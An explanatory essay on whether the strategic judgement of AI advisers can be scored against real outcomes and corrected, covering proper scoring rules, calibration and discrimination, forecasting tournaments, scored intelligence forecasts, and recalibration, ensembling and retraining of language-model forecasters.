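# Can AI strategic judgement be scored against real outcomes and corrected?

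## What does it mean to score strategic judgement?

Strategic judgement means judging which of several costly, hard-to-reverse courses of action will turn out best. Boards exercise it when they decide whether to buy a rival, and governments when they decide whether to commit to a weapons programme. Some decision-makers now ask large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, for advice on such decisions, which raises the question of how good that advice is, as it does with human consultants.

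Scoring is one way to test strategic judgement. The client asks the adviser (the model or person whose judgement is wanted) for a view that someone can check later. Once the realised outcome is known, meaning what happened, as judged by a rule fixed in advance, the client computes a score from the view and the outcome. Meteorologists have long scored forecasts this way. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) proposed the best-known formula while the US Weather Bureau was trying it out on six-hour rain forecasts.

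A hypothetical company sells in one country and is considering a second. It can enter the new market on its own, enter through a local partner, or wait two years and reconsider. In January 2027 the board describes the situation to a model and asks which option to choose. Organisations will be slow to hand over this kind of decision. *Can AI Do Strategy?* (Csaszar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the introduction to a special issue of *Strategy Science*, sorts decisions into four tiers by how much discretion a machine would receive. It places market entry in the top tier, with mergers and changes of business model.

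### The loop in five steps

The loop runs: elicit, record, resolve, score, revise. Each step can go wrong in its own way.

Elicitation means getting the adviser to state its judgement in a form that can be checked later. If the board only asks "should we enter?", it may get several paragraphs of sensible considerations that fit any outcome. A probability for a specific event by a specific date is harder to reinterpret afterwards. But the board may choose an event because it is easy to check, even though the decision depends on something else.

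To record the judgement, the company stores the probability with its date, the exact wording of the question and the material the adviser was given. Without that record, people misremember the advice, usually in their own favour. Tests on past events risk leakage, where information about the outcome reaches a model that is supposed to be predicting it. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, guard against this with a cutoff date. One of their questions was whether the Trump administration would announce a suspension or end of the 50% tariffs on Indian imports before 1 March 2026. The model was given news articles up to 15 January, and the outcome came from later articles.

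A question resolves when someone establishes and records its outcome. The work is mostly clerical, but it has an error rate. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had language models write 1,499 questions about public events and resolve them some months later. A human expert then checked 100 of them. Three deserved annulment because the data did not exist. A US government shutdown had halted one data series, and in the other two cases the source named in the question never published the figure. The automatic resolver got four of the hundred wrong, two of them by missing an annulment. Metaculus, a forecasting platform where people write the questions, has historically annulled about 8%. Questions are probably harder to resolve from a company's own books than from public news. Whether the new unit "breaks even"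 depends on how much of head office's costs the accountants charge to it, and the managers who settle that may have argued for the entry.

A score is a number calculated from the probability an adviser gave and what then happened. If the formula is badly chosen, an adviser gets the best score by exaggerating their confidence. Even with a good formula, the score from one outcome is little evidence of an adviser's skill, since events to which an excellent adviser gives a 70% chance don't happen three times in ten.

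Revision changes the adviser or the way the client consults it. The client can adjust the stated probabilities by a fixed rule, supply different documents, or ask the question differently. A developer can also retrain the model by reinforcement learning, which gives its answers numerical rewards and makes the higher-rewarded ones more likely. Any of these revisions can change something that wasn't at fault. If the company enters the market, a recession follows and the new unit loses money, revising the adviser in response to that loss may remove a sound habit. Csaszar and colleagues also warn of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target.

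### A forecast, a conditional forecast and a recommendation

The board might receive any of three kinds of answer. "Rivals will cut prices within a year, 70%" is a forecast. "If we enter on our own, there is a 40% chance of break-even in three years" is a conditional forecast, which gives the probability of an outcome if the company chooses a particular option. "Wait" is a recommendation.

A forecast that isn't conditional on a decision can be accurate but useless for making that decision. Suppose the adviser thinks rivals will cut prices with 90% probability if the company enters the market and 50% if it stays out, and considers the two choices equally likely. Its overall forecast of a price cut is then 70%, the average of the two. The board needs the two separate probabilities to compare its options, and it can't work them out from the 70% alone.

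Csaszar and colleagues draw the same distinction with two questions adapted from the computer scientist Judea Pearl: "What will happen if X continues?" and "What happens if I do X?" In their example, analysts at the delivery company DoorDash might see that customers with discount coupons buy more, and conclude that the company should hand out more coupons. A closer analysis could show that coupons change the behaviour of only some customers, while the rest would have bought anyway. Similarly, companies that enter a market through a partner may break even more often simply because good local partners accept only strong companies. Someone who forecasts from those records will do well on companies that already have a partner but mislead a weak company that is deciding whether to look for one. A conditional forecast also can't be scored if its condition is never met, so if the company waits,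 there is no outcome to check the 40% against.

A recommendation combines conditional forecasts with what the client wants and how much it can afford to lose, but does not itself state a probability. For example, entering a market alone might offer a 40% chance of gaining €50 million and a 60% chance of losing €20 million, for an expected gain of €8 million. Entering with a partner might offer a 55% chance of gaining €15 million and a 45% chance of losing €8 million, for an expected gain of €4.65 million. Entering alone has the higher expected gain despite its lower chance of success, but a board should still refuse it if a €20 million loss would ruin the company. Two advisers can therefore agree on every probability and recommend different options without either being wrong about the facts.

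### Turning "wait" into questions that resolve

Suppose a model advises a board: "Wait. The established sellers will defend their position, and demand is not there yet." This advice raises several questions about the future that are clear in intent but worded too loosely for anyone to resolve objectively. Bosse and colleagues call these "proto-questions", and someone has to tighten the wording of each one.

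| Part of the advice | Question that can resolve | Adviser's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Established sellers will defend their position | If the company enters alone by 30 June 2027, will at least two of the three largest sellers cut the list price of their best-selling model by 10% or more by 30 June 2028? | 90% |
| Demand is not there yet | Will the national statistics office report sales of fewer than 400,000 units for 2027? | 75% |
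| Entering now would not pay (implied) | If the company enters alone by 30 June 2027, will the new unit's cumulative operating profit be zero or more on 30 June 2030? | 40% |
| Waiting keeps the choice open (implied) | If the company waits, will at least one of the five largest distributors be free of exclusive contracts on 1 January 2029? | 80% |

Half of the items in the table were missing from the original two-sentence advice. Writing them out is useful because the case for waiting fails if the distributors sign with someone else in the meantime, and the original advice gave the board no reason to check for that.

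Policy researchers have used the same technique on larger subjects. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, started from the observation that policymakers' big questions often cannot be forecast directly. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Campaigns combine stakeholder and crowd judgment to inform complex policy issues* describes how organisers attach measurable quantities to such a question. For the relationship between the US Department of Defense and Silicon Valley, one quantity was the value of the department's contracts with the five big technology companies in 2024. Participants who expected the relationship to improve gave forecasts half a billion dollars higher than those who did not. The forecasts therefore reflected some of the larger disagreement, but this does not show that contract value measures the relationship.

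The translation loses a good deal of information. A threshold treats a unit that breaks even by one euro the same as one that makes a fortune. Even if all four answers in the table favour the adviser, waiting may still be the mistake because of something no one thought to ask about. *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, which presents a method from RAND and Metaculus, acknowledges that narrow, carefully worded questions are "not that useful in isolation", and derives sets of them from scenarios. Long waits for answers make the problem worse. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* describes a trade-off between rigour and relevance, since the questions that matter most for policy may take decades to resolve rigorously.

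Filtering questions also creates a selection effect. Bosse and colleagues began with 14,073 drafted questions and kept 1,499 after filtering for quality, ambiguity, resolvability and duplicates. Such filters favour events that leave a clear public trace, but much of what decides a market entry, such as whether the partner is trustworthy or the new country manager is competent, leaves none. Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026), a proposal for AI forecasting tools, offers a modest remedy by having the tool explain how its precise questions may differ from what the user had in mind.

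### Two scoring formulas

Write p for the stated probability and y for the outcome, 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The Brier score is

(p − y)²

and lower is better. A 70% forecast costs (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Brier himself added up the squared gaps for both possibilities, rain and no rain, so his scores run from 0 to 2 and are twice the modern ones. The logarithmic score is −ln p if the event happens and −ln(1 − p) if it does not, again with lower being better.

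| Stated probability | Brier, event happens | Brier, it does not | Logarithmic, event happens | Logarithmic, it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 1.20 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.61 |

Squaring the gap gives forecasters an incentive to report their honest assessment. The statistician Tilmann Gneiting explains why this matters using the example of an adviser who supplies forecasts to a company. The company expects the adviser's best assessment, but the adviser will give it only if honesty yields the best expected score. A formula with that property is called a proper scoring rule. Brier had earlier complained that forecasters under arbitrary scoring systems took to "hedging" or "playing the system", because working out how a forecast would affect the score was often easier than analysing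 the weather.

A few lines of algebra show that the Brier score is proper. Let q be what the adviser truly believes and p what it states. By its own lights the event happens with probability q, at a cost of (1 − p)², and fails to happen with probability 1 − q, at a cost of p². The expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The term q(1 − q) does not depend on what the adviser states. The term (p − q)² is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise, so the expected score is best only when the adviser states its true belief. If that belief is 70%, the average penalty is 0.21 for stating 70%, 0.25 for stating 90% and 0.30 for stating 100%.

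Without the square, the penalty would no longer favour honest forecasts. If a company scored its consultants by the plain distance between p and y, a consultant who believed an event was 70% likely would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying so but only 0.30 for claiming certainty, and so would have an incentive to exaggerate.

The logarithmic score is proper too, and differs mainly in how it treats extreme claims. Stephan Kolassa gives a worked example of 64 forecasts with a Brier score of 0.199, somewhat better than the 0.249 from stating the overall frequency every time. Eight of the forecasts were 0%, and two of those were wrong. Another eight were 100%, and one of those was wrong. The logarithmic score gives each of these three errors an infinite penalty, so anyone who uses it in practice has to cap the probabilities. Turtel and colleagues kept theirs between 0.1% and 99.9%, which limits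 the worst penalty to about 6.9.

The choice of scoring rule matters for strategy. If an adviser calls a ruinous outcome impossible and it then happens, the board may want that error to count for more than a dozen small ones. The logarithmic score weights errors this way, unlike the Brier score. No single rule is right for everyone. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) points out that different proper rules can rank two imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data.

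### Calibration and discrimination

An average score can be bad for two reasons. Suppose two advisers looked at the same ten market entries by other companies and gave each one a probability of breaking even within three years. Three broke even.

| Entry | Broke even? | Adviser A | Adviser B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 30% | 80% |
| 2 | yes | 30% | 80% |
| 3 | yes | 30% | 80% |
| 4 | no | 30% | 80% |
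| 5 | no | 30% | 80% |
| 6 | no | 30% | 20% |
| 7 | no | 30% | 20% |
| 8 | no | 30% | 20% |
| 9 | no | 30% | 20% |
| 10 | no | 30% | 20% |
| Average Brier score | | 0.21 | 0.16 |

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so events given a 70% probability should happen about 70% of the time. Adviser A is perfectly calibrated because it gave every entry a 30% chance of breaking even, and three in ten did. But giving every entry the same probability does not help anyone choose between markets. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not, and Adviser A has none. Adviser B discriminates well because every entry that broke even was in its upper group. But it is poorly calibrated, since only 60% of the entries it put at 80% broke even, and none of those it put at 20% did.

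The Brier score is the sum of two scores that match this distinction, calibration and refinement. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) defines the calibration score as the average squared gap between each forecast and the frequency observed when the adviser issued that forecast. The refinement score is the average squared gap between that frequency and the individual outcomes. The Brier score is 0 + 0.21 = 0.21 for A and 0.04 + 0.12 = 0.16 for B.

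The split shows the client what revision can achieve. Anyone can correct B's calibration without changing B itself, by reading its "80%" as 60% and its "20%" as 0%, which would bring its score on these ten cases down to 0.12. Relabelling won't help A, which needs better information or better reasoning. Ten cases are far too few to act on, though, because even an adviser whose 80% forecasts were perfectly calibrated would see three or fewer successes out of five about a quarter of the time.

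A scoring rule used as a training reward can also shift the balance between discrimination and calibration. Turtel and colleagues trained the same language model five times on the same questions, each time with a different proper scoring rule as the reward. The version trained on the Brier score discriminated best, and the version trained on the logarithmic score had the lowest calibration error, 0.043 against 0.057. These gaps are small and each rule had only one training run, so the exact ranking deserves little weight. Still, the comparison is a useful warning that rules that all reward honest forecasts in theory may produce different advisers.

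### What "self-correcting" would require

An adviser or a field corrects itself if people discover its errors and can trace them to a cause, and if errors of that kind then become rarer.

The rain forecasts that Brier examined show the beginnings of this. In a series of 85, it rained only about half the time when the forecasters had put the chance at 80% or more. That exposed the error, and the table of forecasts against frequencies suggested that the forecasters' numbers were related to the weather but their scale needed adjusting. Finding out whether the errors then became rarer requires scoring the next batch of forecasts against a simple baseline, such as the usual frequency of rain, because scores also improve when the weather is easy to predict.

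Market entry makes all three conditions hard to meet. A failed entry is obvious, but if the company waits and misses a good market, nobody may ever notice the mistake. A loss may come from rivals' price cuts, a poor choice of manager or a recession, and the company can't tell which from the final figure alone. The company may not face a comparable decision for another ten years, by which time both the market and the model will have changed.

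Every chess game ends in a win, a loss or a draw under rules that no one disputes. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), says a system can practise a task if it can start again, make many attempts, and have each attempt rewarded by an automatic process. A chess program meets all three conditions. A company cannot undo its entry into a market, one attempt lasts three years, and the reward depends on an argument about overheads. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei proposes that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. This is a rule of thumb drawn from the history of machine learning, but if it is even roughly right, strategy is a poor candidate for training as it stands.

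Some parts of strategy are easier to score than others, however. Forethought holds that forecasting has clear feedback, because questions resolve and people can score the predictions, but that feedback is slower and noisier for scenario planning, which compares the consequences of different actions. An AI adviser could therefore get steadily better at predicting rivals' prices without getting better at recommending what to do.

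Felipe Csaszar, a strategy scholar at the University of Michigan, thinks people can close much of this gap. In *Can AI Do Strategy?* (Chatterji, Csaszar and colleagues, 2026), a debate in the same journal issue, he contrasts strategy with chess and says the decisive question is "whether we can make strategy verifiable enough for AI to learn it". Teppo Felin, on the same panel, denies that AI can do strategy at all. Csaszar wants three kinds of test: prediction tasks, such as forecasting the results of product launches; expert ratings of AI-written plans against human ones; and batteries that measure abilities such as causal reasoning. Only the prediction tasks compare a judgement with a real outcome. His claim can be checked by seeing whether anyone can build such tests for decisions like the market entry, and whether models judge strategy better after learning from them.

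## Has scoring improved the judgement of people and institutions?

Programmes that score forecasts have produced good forecasts of events that resolve within about a year. There is far less evidence that scoring has helped anyone choose between strategies, partly because scorers have mostly left out conditional forecasts. Several institutions tried putting numbers on their judgements and then stopped.

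### When experience teaches

Daniel Kahneman, known for documenting errors of intuition, and Gary Klein, known for studying the good intuitions of firefighters and nurses, agreed in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that skilled intuition requires two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to offer reliable cues to what happens next, and people must have the chance to learn those cues through long practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback. A nurse who senses a newborn's infection before a blood test confirms it has had reliable cues and the chance to learn them. Stock pickers lack such cues, because a stock's price should already reflect any public information about its future value.

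Strategy meets the first condition better than one might expect. Kahneman and Klein consider long-range political events almost unpredictable, but they class warfare with poker, as an uncertain activity in which the best moves still reliably raise the odds of success. A company deciding whether to enter a foreign market probably has useful cues too, such as how rivals treated the last newcomer. The second condition is the bigger problem, because a board makes few such decisions and waits years for each result. *Expertise in Decision Making* (Larrick and Feiler, 2015) compares the ideal learning environment to a video game, where a player who misjudges a jump can try again at once.

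Professionals can also mistake one skill for another. Kahneman and Klein describe analysts who get plenty of feedback on their short-term judgements but only "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous" feedback on their long-term ones. An executive who is good at predicting next quarter's sales may therefore trust a hunch about an acquisition, even though their experience has never tested that kind of judgement.

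Feedback doesn't always change minds. As a young man in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training. The army recorded his assessments and scored them using statistics from the training school, which showed that they predicted almost nothing. Even so, he went on feeling that he understood each candidate.

Robin Hogarth, a psychologist of decision-making, called a learning environment wicked when feedback is missing, late or misleading, and kind when it is plentiful and accurate. In his example of a wicked environment, a New York physician predicted typhoid by feeling patients' tongues, and his predictions always came true because he carried the infection from one patient to the next on his hands.

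In *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015) call a learning environment wicked when the setting where someone learns doesn't match the setting where they use what they learned. They imagine a personnel manager who hires by test score and never sees how the rejected candidates would have performed. If the people hired also get excellent mentors, the test looks better than it is. And if the local university lowers its admission standards, the next applicants will differ from those the manager learned from. Hiring more people averages out random noise, but it may not remove these distortions.

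A company's file of past market entries has the same defects. It contains the entries that managers approved, which probably had the best staff and the most patience from head office. Some date from before customers bought online. A language model that learns about business from the press has a similar problem because journalists, as Hogarth and colleagues note, look for the secrets of success by studying successful companies.

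Larrick and Feiler suggest making up for limited personal experience by learning from other people's. Medical students learn from thousands of past studies before they treat patients, so no doctor has to discover every treatment alone. Companies could pool their decisions in the same way, but they would have to include their failures and the options they turned down, which they have little reason to share.

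### Political experts and forecasting tournaments

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the best-known test of expert judgement about politics, and published the results in 2005. Over roughly two decades he collected forecasts from 284 people who made a living commenting or advising on political and economic trends. He asked, for example, whether a government would hold on to power or a country's debt would grow, over periods of up to about ten years. These questions matter to strategists, but Tetlock did not ask the experts what anyone should do about the events they were forecasting.

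Kahneman and Klein report that Tetlock's experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers on long-range questions. They conclude that large historical developments are too complex to forecast and that the task is "simply impossible". That may go too far, because statistical models beat even the best of the experts. This suggests there were regularities to find, although a formula can also win just by being less overconfident. Elsewhere in the article, Kahneman and Klein accept that algorithms can exploit weak regularities that people miss or use inconsistently. They cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, in which mechanical rules beat human judges in 63, roughly tied in 65 and lost in 8.

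Tetlock then tried to improve forecasters. From 2011 to 2015 the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, ran a forecasting tournament, which his Good Judgment Project won. The project randomly assigned volunteers to get probability training or none, and to work alone or in teams, so it could measure each effect separately. By Tetlock's account, about an hour of training improved accuracy by roughly 10%, and teams were 23% more accurate than individuals. Forecasters were overconfident by only about 3 percentage points to begin with, and training and teamwork together cut that to 1.

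Selecting the best people also helped. After each year, the project took the top 2% of forecasters, called them superforecasters and put them in teams together. Tetlock reports that they became about 50% more accurate in the following year. If they had merely been lucky, their accuracy would have fallen back towards the average. But their new teammates were also excellent, so the gain reflects both selection and the effect of working with strong forecasters.

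The evidence for training and teamwork is strong because participants were assigned to them at random. The effect of scoring is harder to measure because everyone in the tournament received scores. Most of the questions also resolved within months and had clear answers, such as whether a leader would leave office by a given date, which made the tournament what Hogarth calls a kind environment.

### Scoring intelligence analysts in Canada

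Strategic intelligence is closer to an adviser's work, because analysts write for ministers and officials who have decisions to make. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts by 15 analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa for the Canadian government. The analysts had given each forecast a probability in internal drafts between 2005 and 2011. One forecast gave a 10% chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. Two experts from outside the analysts' division determined what had happened, and they agreed on 90% of the 50 outcomes that both judged.

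The analysts' forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.074. Giving every event the same probability, equal to the overall frequency, would have scored 0.24. The analysts put 94% of events on the correct side of 50%. Senior analysts were better than junior ones at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not, so experience seemed to help, which it had not done among Tetlock's experts.

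By one measure, the Canadian analysts' forecasts explained 76% of the variation in outcomes, against about 20% for the best of Tetlock's experts. Mandel and Barnes suggest that accountability helps explain the gap, because analysts must defend their forecasts to managers and sceptical readers. The two groups also faced different questions. Tetlock set the questions for his experts, whereas the analysts wrote their own forecasts, on shorter horizons, so nobody knows how they would have done on Tetlock's questions.

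The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. Events they called likely happened even more often than they said, and events they called unlikely happened less often. Mandel and Barnes corrected this after the fact by pushing each probability f away from 50% with the formula

t = fᵃ / (fᵃ + (1 − f)ᵃ).

When a is 1, nothing changes, and larger values of a make the forecasts more extreme. A value of 2.2 gave the best calibration. To make the correction usable, they then rounded each result to the nearest value on the analysts' own scale:

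| Analyst's probability | Corrected probability |
|---|---|
| 0% or 10% | 0% |
| 25% | 10% |
| 40% | 25% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 75% |
| 75% | 90% |
| 90% or 100% | 100% |

The adjustment reduced the typical gap between stated probability and observed frequency from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points. Mandel and Barnes chose its parameter, 2.2, to fit these same forecasts, so the gain on new ones would probably be smaller. Rounding the adjusted probabilities also turns 90% into certainty. If one such forecast were wrong, the logarithmic penalty would be infinite, and a minister might lose trust in the forecasts.

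A correction like this is worth adopting only if the bias persists. Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, scored another 2,013 forecasts, which analysts had expressed in words such as "likely", and again found that the analysts were skilled but underconfident. Scoring therefore revealed a consistent error and suggested a simple way to correct it. Neither result shows that the analysts improved after seeing their scores.

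Mandel and Barnes started from 3,881 judgements, of which 15% were conditional forecasts. The analysts attached numbers only to unconditional forecasts, so nobody scored the conditional ones. This is the most important detail for strategy, because a client choosing between options needs conditional forecasts most.

### Company markets and a scenario graded in public

Some companies have used prediction markets, in which employees trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price can be read as a probability. The economists Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz studied markets at Google, Ford and an unnamed basic-materials company. The markets' forecasts had up to 25% lower squared error than those of the companies' experts. Google's employees were too optimistic about Google, but the markets' errors generally shrank over time, as experienced traders bet against the mispricing and less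 skilled traders dropped out. This is some of the better evidence of an institution correcting itself through scoring.

The questions were mostly operational. Ford's market forecast weekly vehicle sales, and Google's covered topics such as product demand and whether projects would launch on time, often within a quarter. A board considering a new market would like to know these things, but an accurate launch-date forecast doesn't show whether the product was worth launching.

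A more ambitious example comes from the AI Futures Project, a small research group led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario with dated predictions. In it, AI companies automate their own research and soon build systems far more capable than people. Early in 2026 the group graded the predictions for 2025. It judged that measurable quantities had advanced at about two-thirds of the predicted pace and that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

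The group has also changed its forecasts in both directions. In December 2025, before it published the grades, it released a new forecasting model that put the full automation of coding about three years later than its previous model had, mainly because it lowered its estimate of how much partly automated research would speed up progress. In April 2026 it moved its dates earlier. Publishing the grades and the revisions lets outsiders check both, which few strategists allow. But the forecasters graded their own forecasts, and at least one large revision came from rethinking the model rather than from the grades. The scenario's main strategic choice, whether to slow down or keep racing, comes late in 2027, so the 2025 grades couldn't test it.

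### Why institutions stop keeping score

In January 1976 the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) began putting percentages on judgements in some of its reports. One of the generals behind the idea thought that if weather forecasters could use numbers, intelligence analysts could too. Marchio (2014) describes the practice in *If the Weatherman Can*, using declassified files and interviews. The agency surveyed 750 readers, and most of the 128 who replied liked the percentages. In July the agency extended them to all the major judgements in one of its main report series. The practice lasted at least until August 1977 and probably faded within a few years.

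Marchio thinks a main cause was the departure of the officials who had pushed for it. The deputy defence secretary who had demanded clearer estimates left in January 1977, and the agency's director left seven months later. An analyst from the time also recalled that the agency had not consistently tracked whether its judgements came true. Its analysts therefore did the awkward work of stating probabilities but had no way to learn whether events they rated 70% likely happened about 70% of the time.

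Scores also expose people's errors, and senior people have the most to lose. Mandel and Barnes suspect that intelligence agencies are apprehensive about what a scorecard would reveal. Vague language protects people from this scrutiny. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff reviewed the plan for the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba and privately put its chances at about 30%. According to *Value of Precision* (2017), they told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote the report thought readers would read this as "not too good", but Kennedy took it as encouragement. Afterwards Kennedy resented his advisers' lack of clarity, but they had not given him a written number he could hold them to.

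Analysts also have a more respectable objection, which is that numbers can mislead. *Towards an evidence-based approach to communicating uncertainty in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, 2018) reports this worry among Canadian analysts, who also found it hard to put a number on such uncertain events. Some of the DIA's analysts likewise feared that a percentage would make a hunch look like a measurement. The worry is reasonable, but words can mislead in the same way and are harder to check. *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) found that forecasts lose a good deal of accuracy when readers supply their own meanings for words like "probable".

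Many decision-makers see little need for numerical probabilities. In 1977 a study based on interviews with 97 producers and readers of US intelligence found little concern about words like "probably", and nobody cited the numerical experiments as an example to follow. A minister who knows that a ceasefire has a 60% chance of lasting the year still doesn't know whether to send peacekeepers. If forecasts seldom address the choice at hand, it is rational for a busy person to ignore even accurate ones.

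Writing questions with clear outcomes also takes work, and so does finding the answers. In the Canadian study, about a fifth of the numerical forecasts had no clear outcome, usually because the wording was too loose. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (2018) describes a workaround in which people read a report and write down the probability its words suggest, but this adds another layer of interpretation. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* points out that the difficulty grows with the time horizon. Mandel says in the magazine Policy Options that it is no surprise agencies hardly ever track outcomes, given how long it takes.

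Scoring has lasted where it takes little effort and someone needs it. Weather forecasters learn within a day whether it rained, and forecasts are their whole product. Lenders have largely replaced loan officers' judgement with algorithms, and they have to record defaults anyway. The Canadian work had neither advantage but went on for about a decade. Barnes began it as quality control and was already tracking outcomes when Mandel offered to do the statistics. The finished reports in the first study omitted the probabilities, which probably made the exercise less threatening but also meant that ministers never saw them.

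### What changes when the adviser is a model

A language model has no career to protect, so it can state a probability on every question. It can also do much of the clerical work of scoring. The automated system that Bosse and colleagues built wrote and resolved its own questions about public events with few errors, which makes clerical work a much weaker reason for giving up on scoring than it used to be. A model can also answer the same question about hundreds of companies in an afternoon, while a committee might answer it for only one.

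If a model gives an acquisition a 25% chance of succeeding and the chief executive goes ahead, the record could hurt the chief executive's career. That gives managers a reason to ask vague questions, or to keep the model away from the decisions they care about most. The company selling the model would also prefer to publish flattering scores. Managers might instead trust the model too much. Kahneman and Klein cite evidence that people become less vigilant once an algorithm is in charge, and they want humans to keep monitoring its performance and any change in the environment.

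Honest answers from a model also don't make a wicked environment kind. The company will still try only one option, and the model's training data may include thousands of market entries, but not the failures and rejected plans that nobody wrote up.

An AI model's track record may not stay relevant for long. A human adviser with ten years of scored forecasts is recognisably the same person at the end, but a company may replace its AI model every year. By the time a three-year forecast resolves, the board may be consulting a newer model whose three-year forecasts have yet to resolve.

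## Do models forecast better when they are revised against real outcomes?

Language models usually forecast public events better after developers revise them against real outcomes, at least when the outcomes arrive within about three months. Much of the improvement is in calibration, and a simple correction to a model's probabilities can sometimes produce much of the same improvement. The best AI systems rival expert human forecasters in tournaments, but when researchers compared retrained models with betting markets in 2026, the models did worse.

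A client can revise an AI adviser without changing the model itself, by adjusting the probabilities it gives, giving more weight to the better of several models, or supplying notes on past errors. Retraining changes the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its answers.

### Correcting the probabilities

The most common correction is Platt scaling. It turns a probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), raises them to a power a, multiplies them by a constant c and turns the result back into a probability. The values of a and c come from past forecasts and their outcomes. Forecasts move away from 50% if a is above 1 and towards it if a is below 1, while c moves them all up or down. Mandel and Barnes's correction for Canadian intelligence analysts is the same formula with c set to 1.

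Language models tend to hedge as those analysts did. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, compares several statistical corrections and finds that Platt scaling gives the lowest Brier score. But the correction can also make forecasts worse. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) multiplied the log-odds of each forecast by √3, a value taken from earlier work and not fitted to its own models' record. This turns a forecast of 70% into 81%, and it worsened the Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1542, evidently because the models didn't hedge enough to need such a large correction. A company that uses a correction fitted to someone else's forecasts takes the same risk.

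Fitting the correction to the right outcomes can make a large difference. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) fits a and c separately for each model and subject area. Brier scores fell by 0.077 to 0.102 for four untrained models, but only by 0.001 to 0.007 for three models already trained on the task. Most of the untrained models' disadvantage therefore came from how they used the probability scale. These figures are an upper limit, according to the study, because the correction needs known outcomes from the same subject the client is asking about. Even a well-fitted correction keeps the forecasts in the same order, so it can't improve discrimination.

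A company with few outcomes also has to decide how much to trust a correction fitted to them. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) blends a general correction with one specific to the type of question, and gives the specific one a weight of n/(n + 50), where n is the number of past outcomes of that type. A company with five past market entries would therefore give its market-entry correction a weight of 9%, compared with 50% if it had fifty.

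Repeated forecasts about the same question share one outcome, so a board that asks about one acquisition every month for a year has twelve forecasts but only one outcome to score them against. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) tests its correction by leaving out one forecast at a time and fitting the formula to the rest. It warns that the results may be too optimistic, because forecasts made on other dates about the same question stay in the data.

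### Weighting several models

Combining models helps because they make different errors. For two forecasts p₁ and p₂ of the same event, the Brier score of their average is

((p₁ − y)² + (p₂ − y)²)/2 − (p₁ − p₂)²/4.

Averaging two forecasts gives a score that is lower, and so better, than the average of their separate scores by a quarter of the squared gap between the forecasts. If one model gives 60%, another gives 80% and the event happens, their scores are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10. A 70% forecast scores 0.09. Averaging gains nothing if the two models always agree, and it can worsen a good model's score if the other model is bad enough, so past outcomes should determine how much weight each model gets.

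*Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a March 2026 guest post on the website of Thinking Machines, whose training service Mantic used, describes how Mantic, a forecasting company, looked for the best mix of five forecasts. The best mix contained two forecasts from a model Mantic had trained itself and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Combining GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro helped little because their predictions were so similar. Grok 4 was the hardest to replace because it was accurate and its predictions differed from the others. Mantic seems to have used the same questions to choose the mix and to score it, so the mix's advantage would probably be smaller on new questions.

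The gain can be small even with thousands of outcomes. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* combines a language model with an outside forecast, using a formula fitted to earlier outcomes. On 4,974 questions, the combination scored 0.0732, about 3% better than the 0.0757 scored by the outside forecast alone after recalibration. The researchers had these questions at hand while developing the method.

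The right model also depends on how many forecasts the client will combine. Turtel and colleagues compared five scoring rules as training rewards and estimated how much of each model's improvement came from less bias, more relevant information and less noise (random variation in its forecasts). Training on the logarithmic score reduced noise most, while training on the Brier score added the most information. Averaging many forecasts removes much of the noise, so a client who does that may prefer the Brier-trained model. A board that acts on a single forecast has a reason to prefer the model trained on the logarithmic score, because its forecasts vary less.

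### A written memory of past errors

A system can also keep notes on its errors and give them to the model before the next forecast. In *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026), a language model revises a statistical program's numerical forecast. Once the real figures arrive, the system compares them with both the original forecast and the revision to test whether the revision helped. The accuracy of the final forecast alone would not show this. The system then writes a structured lesson into a memory bank, which the model consults the next time it considers a revision.

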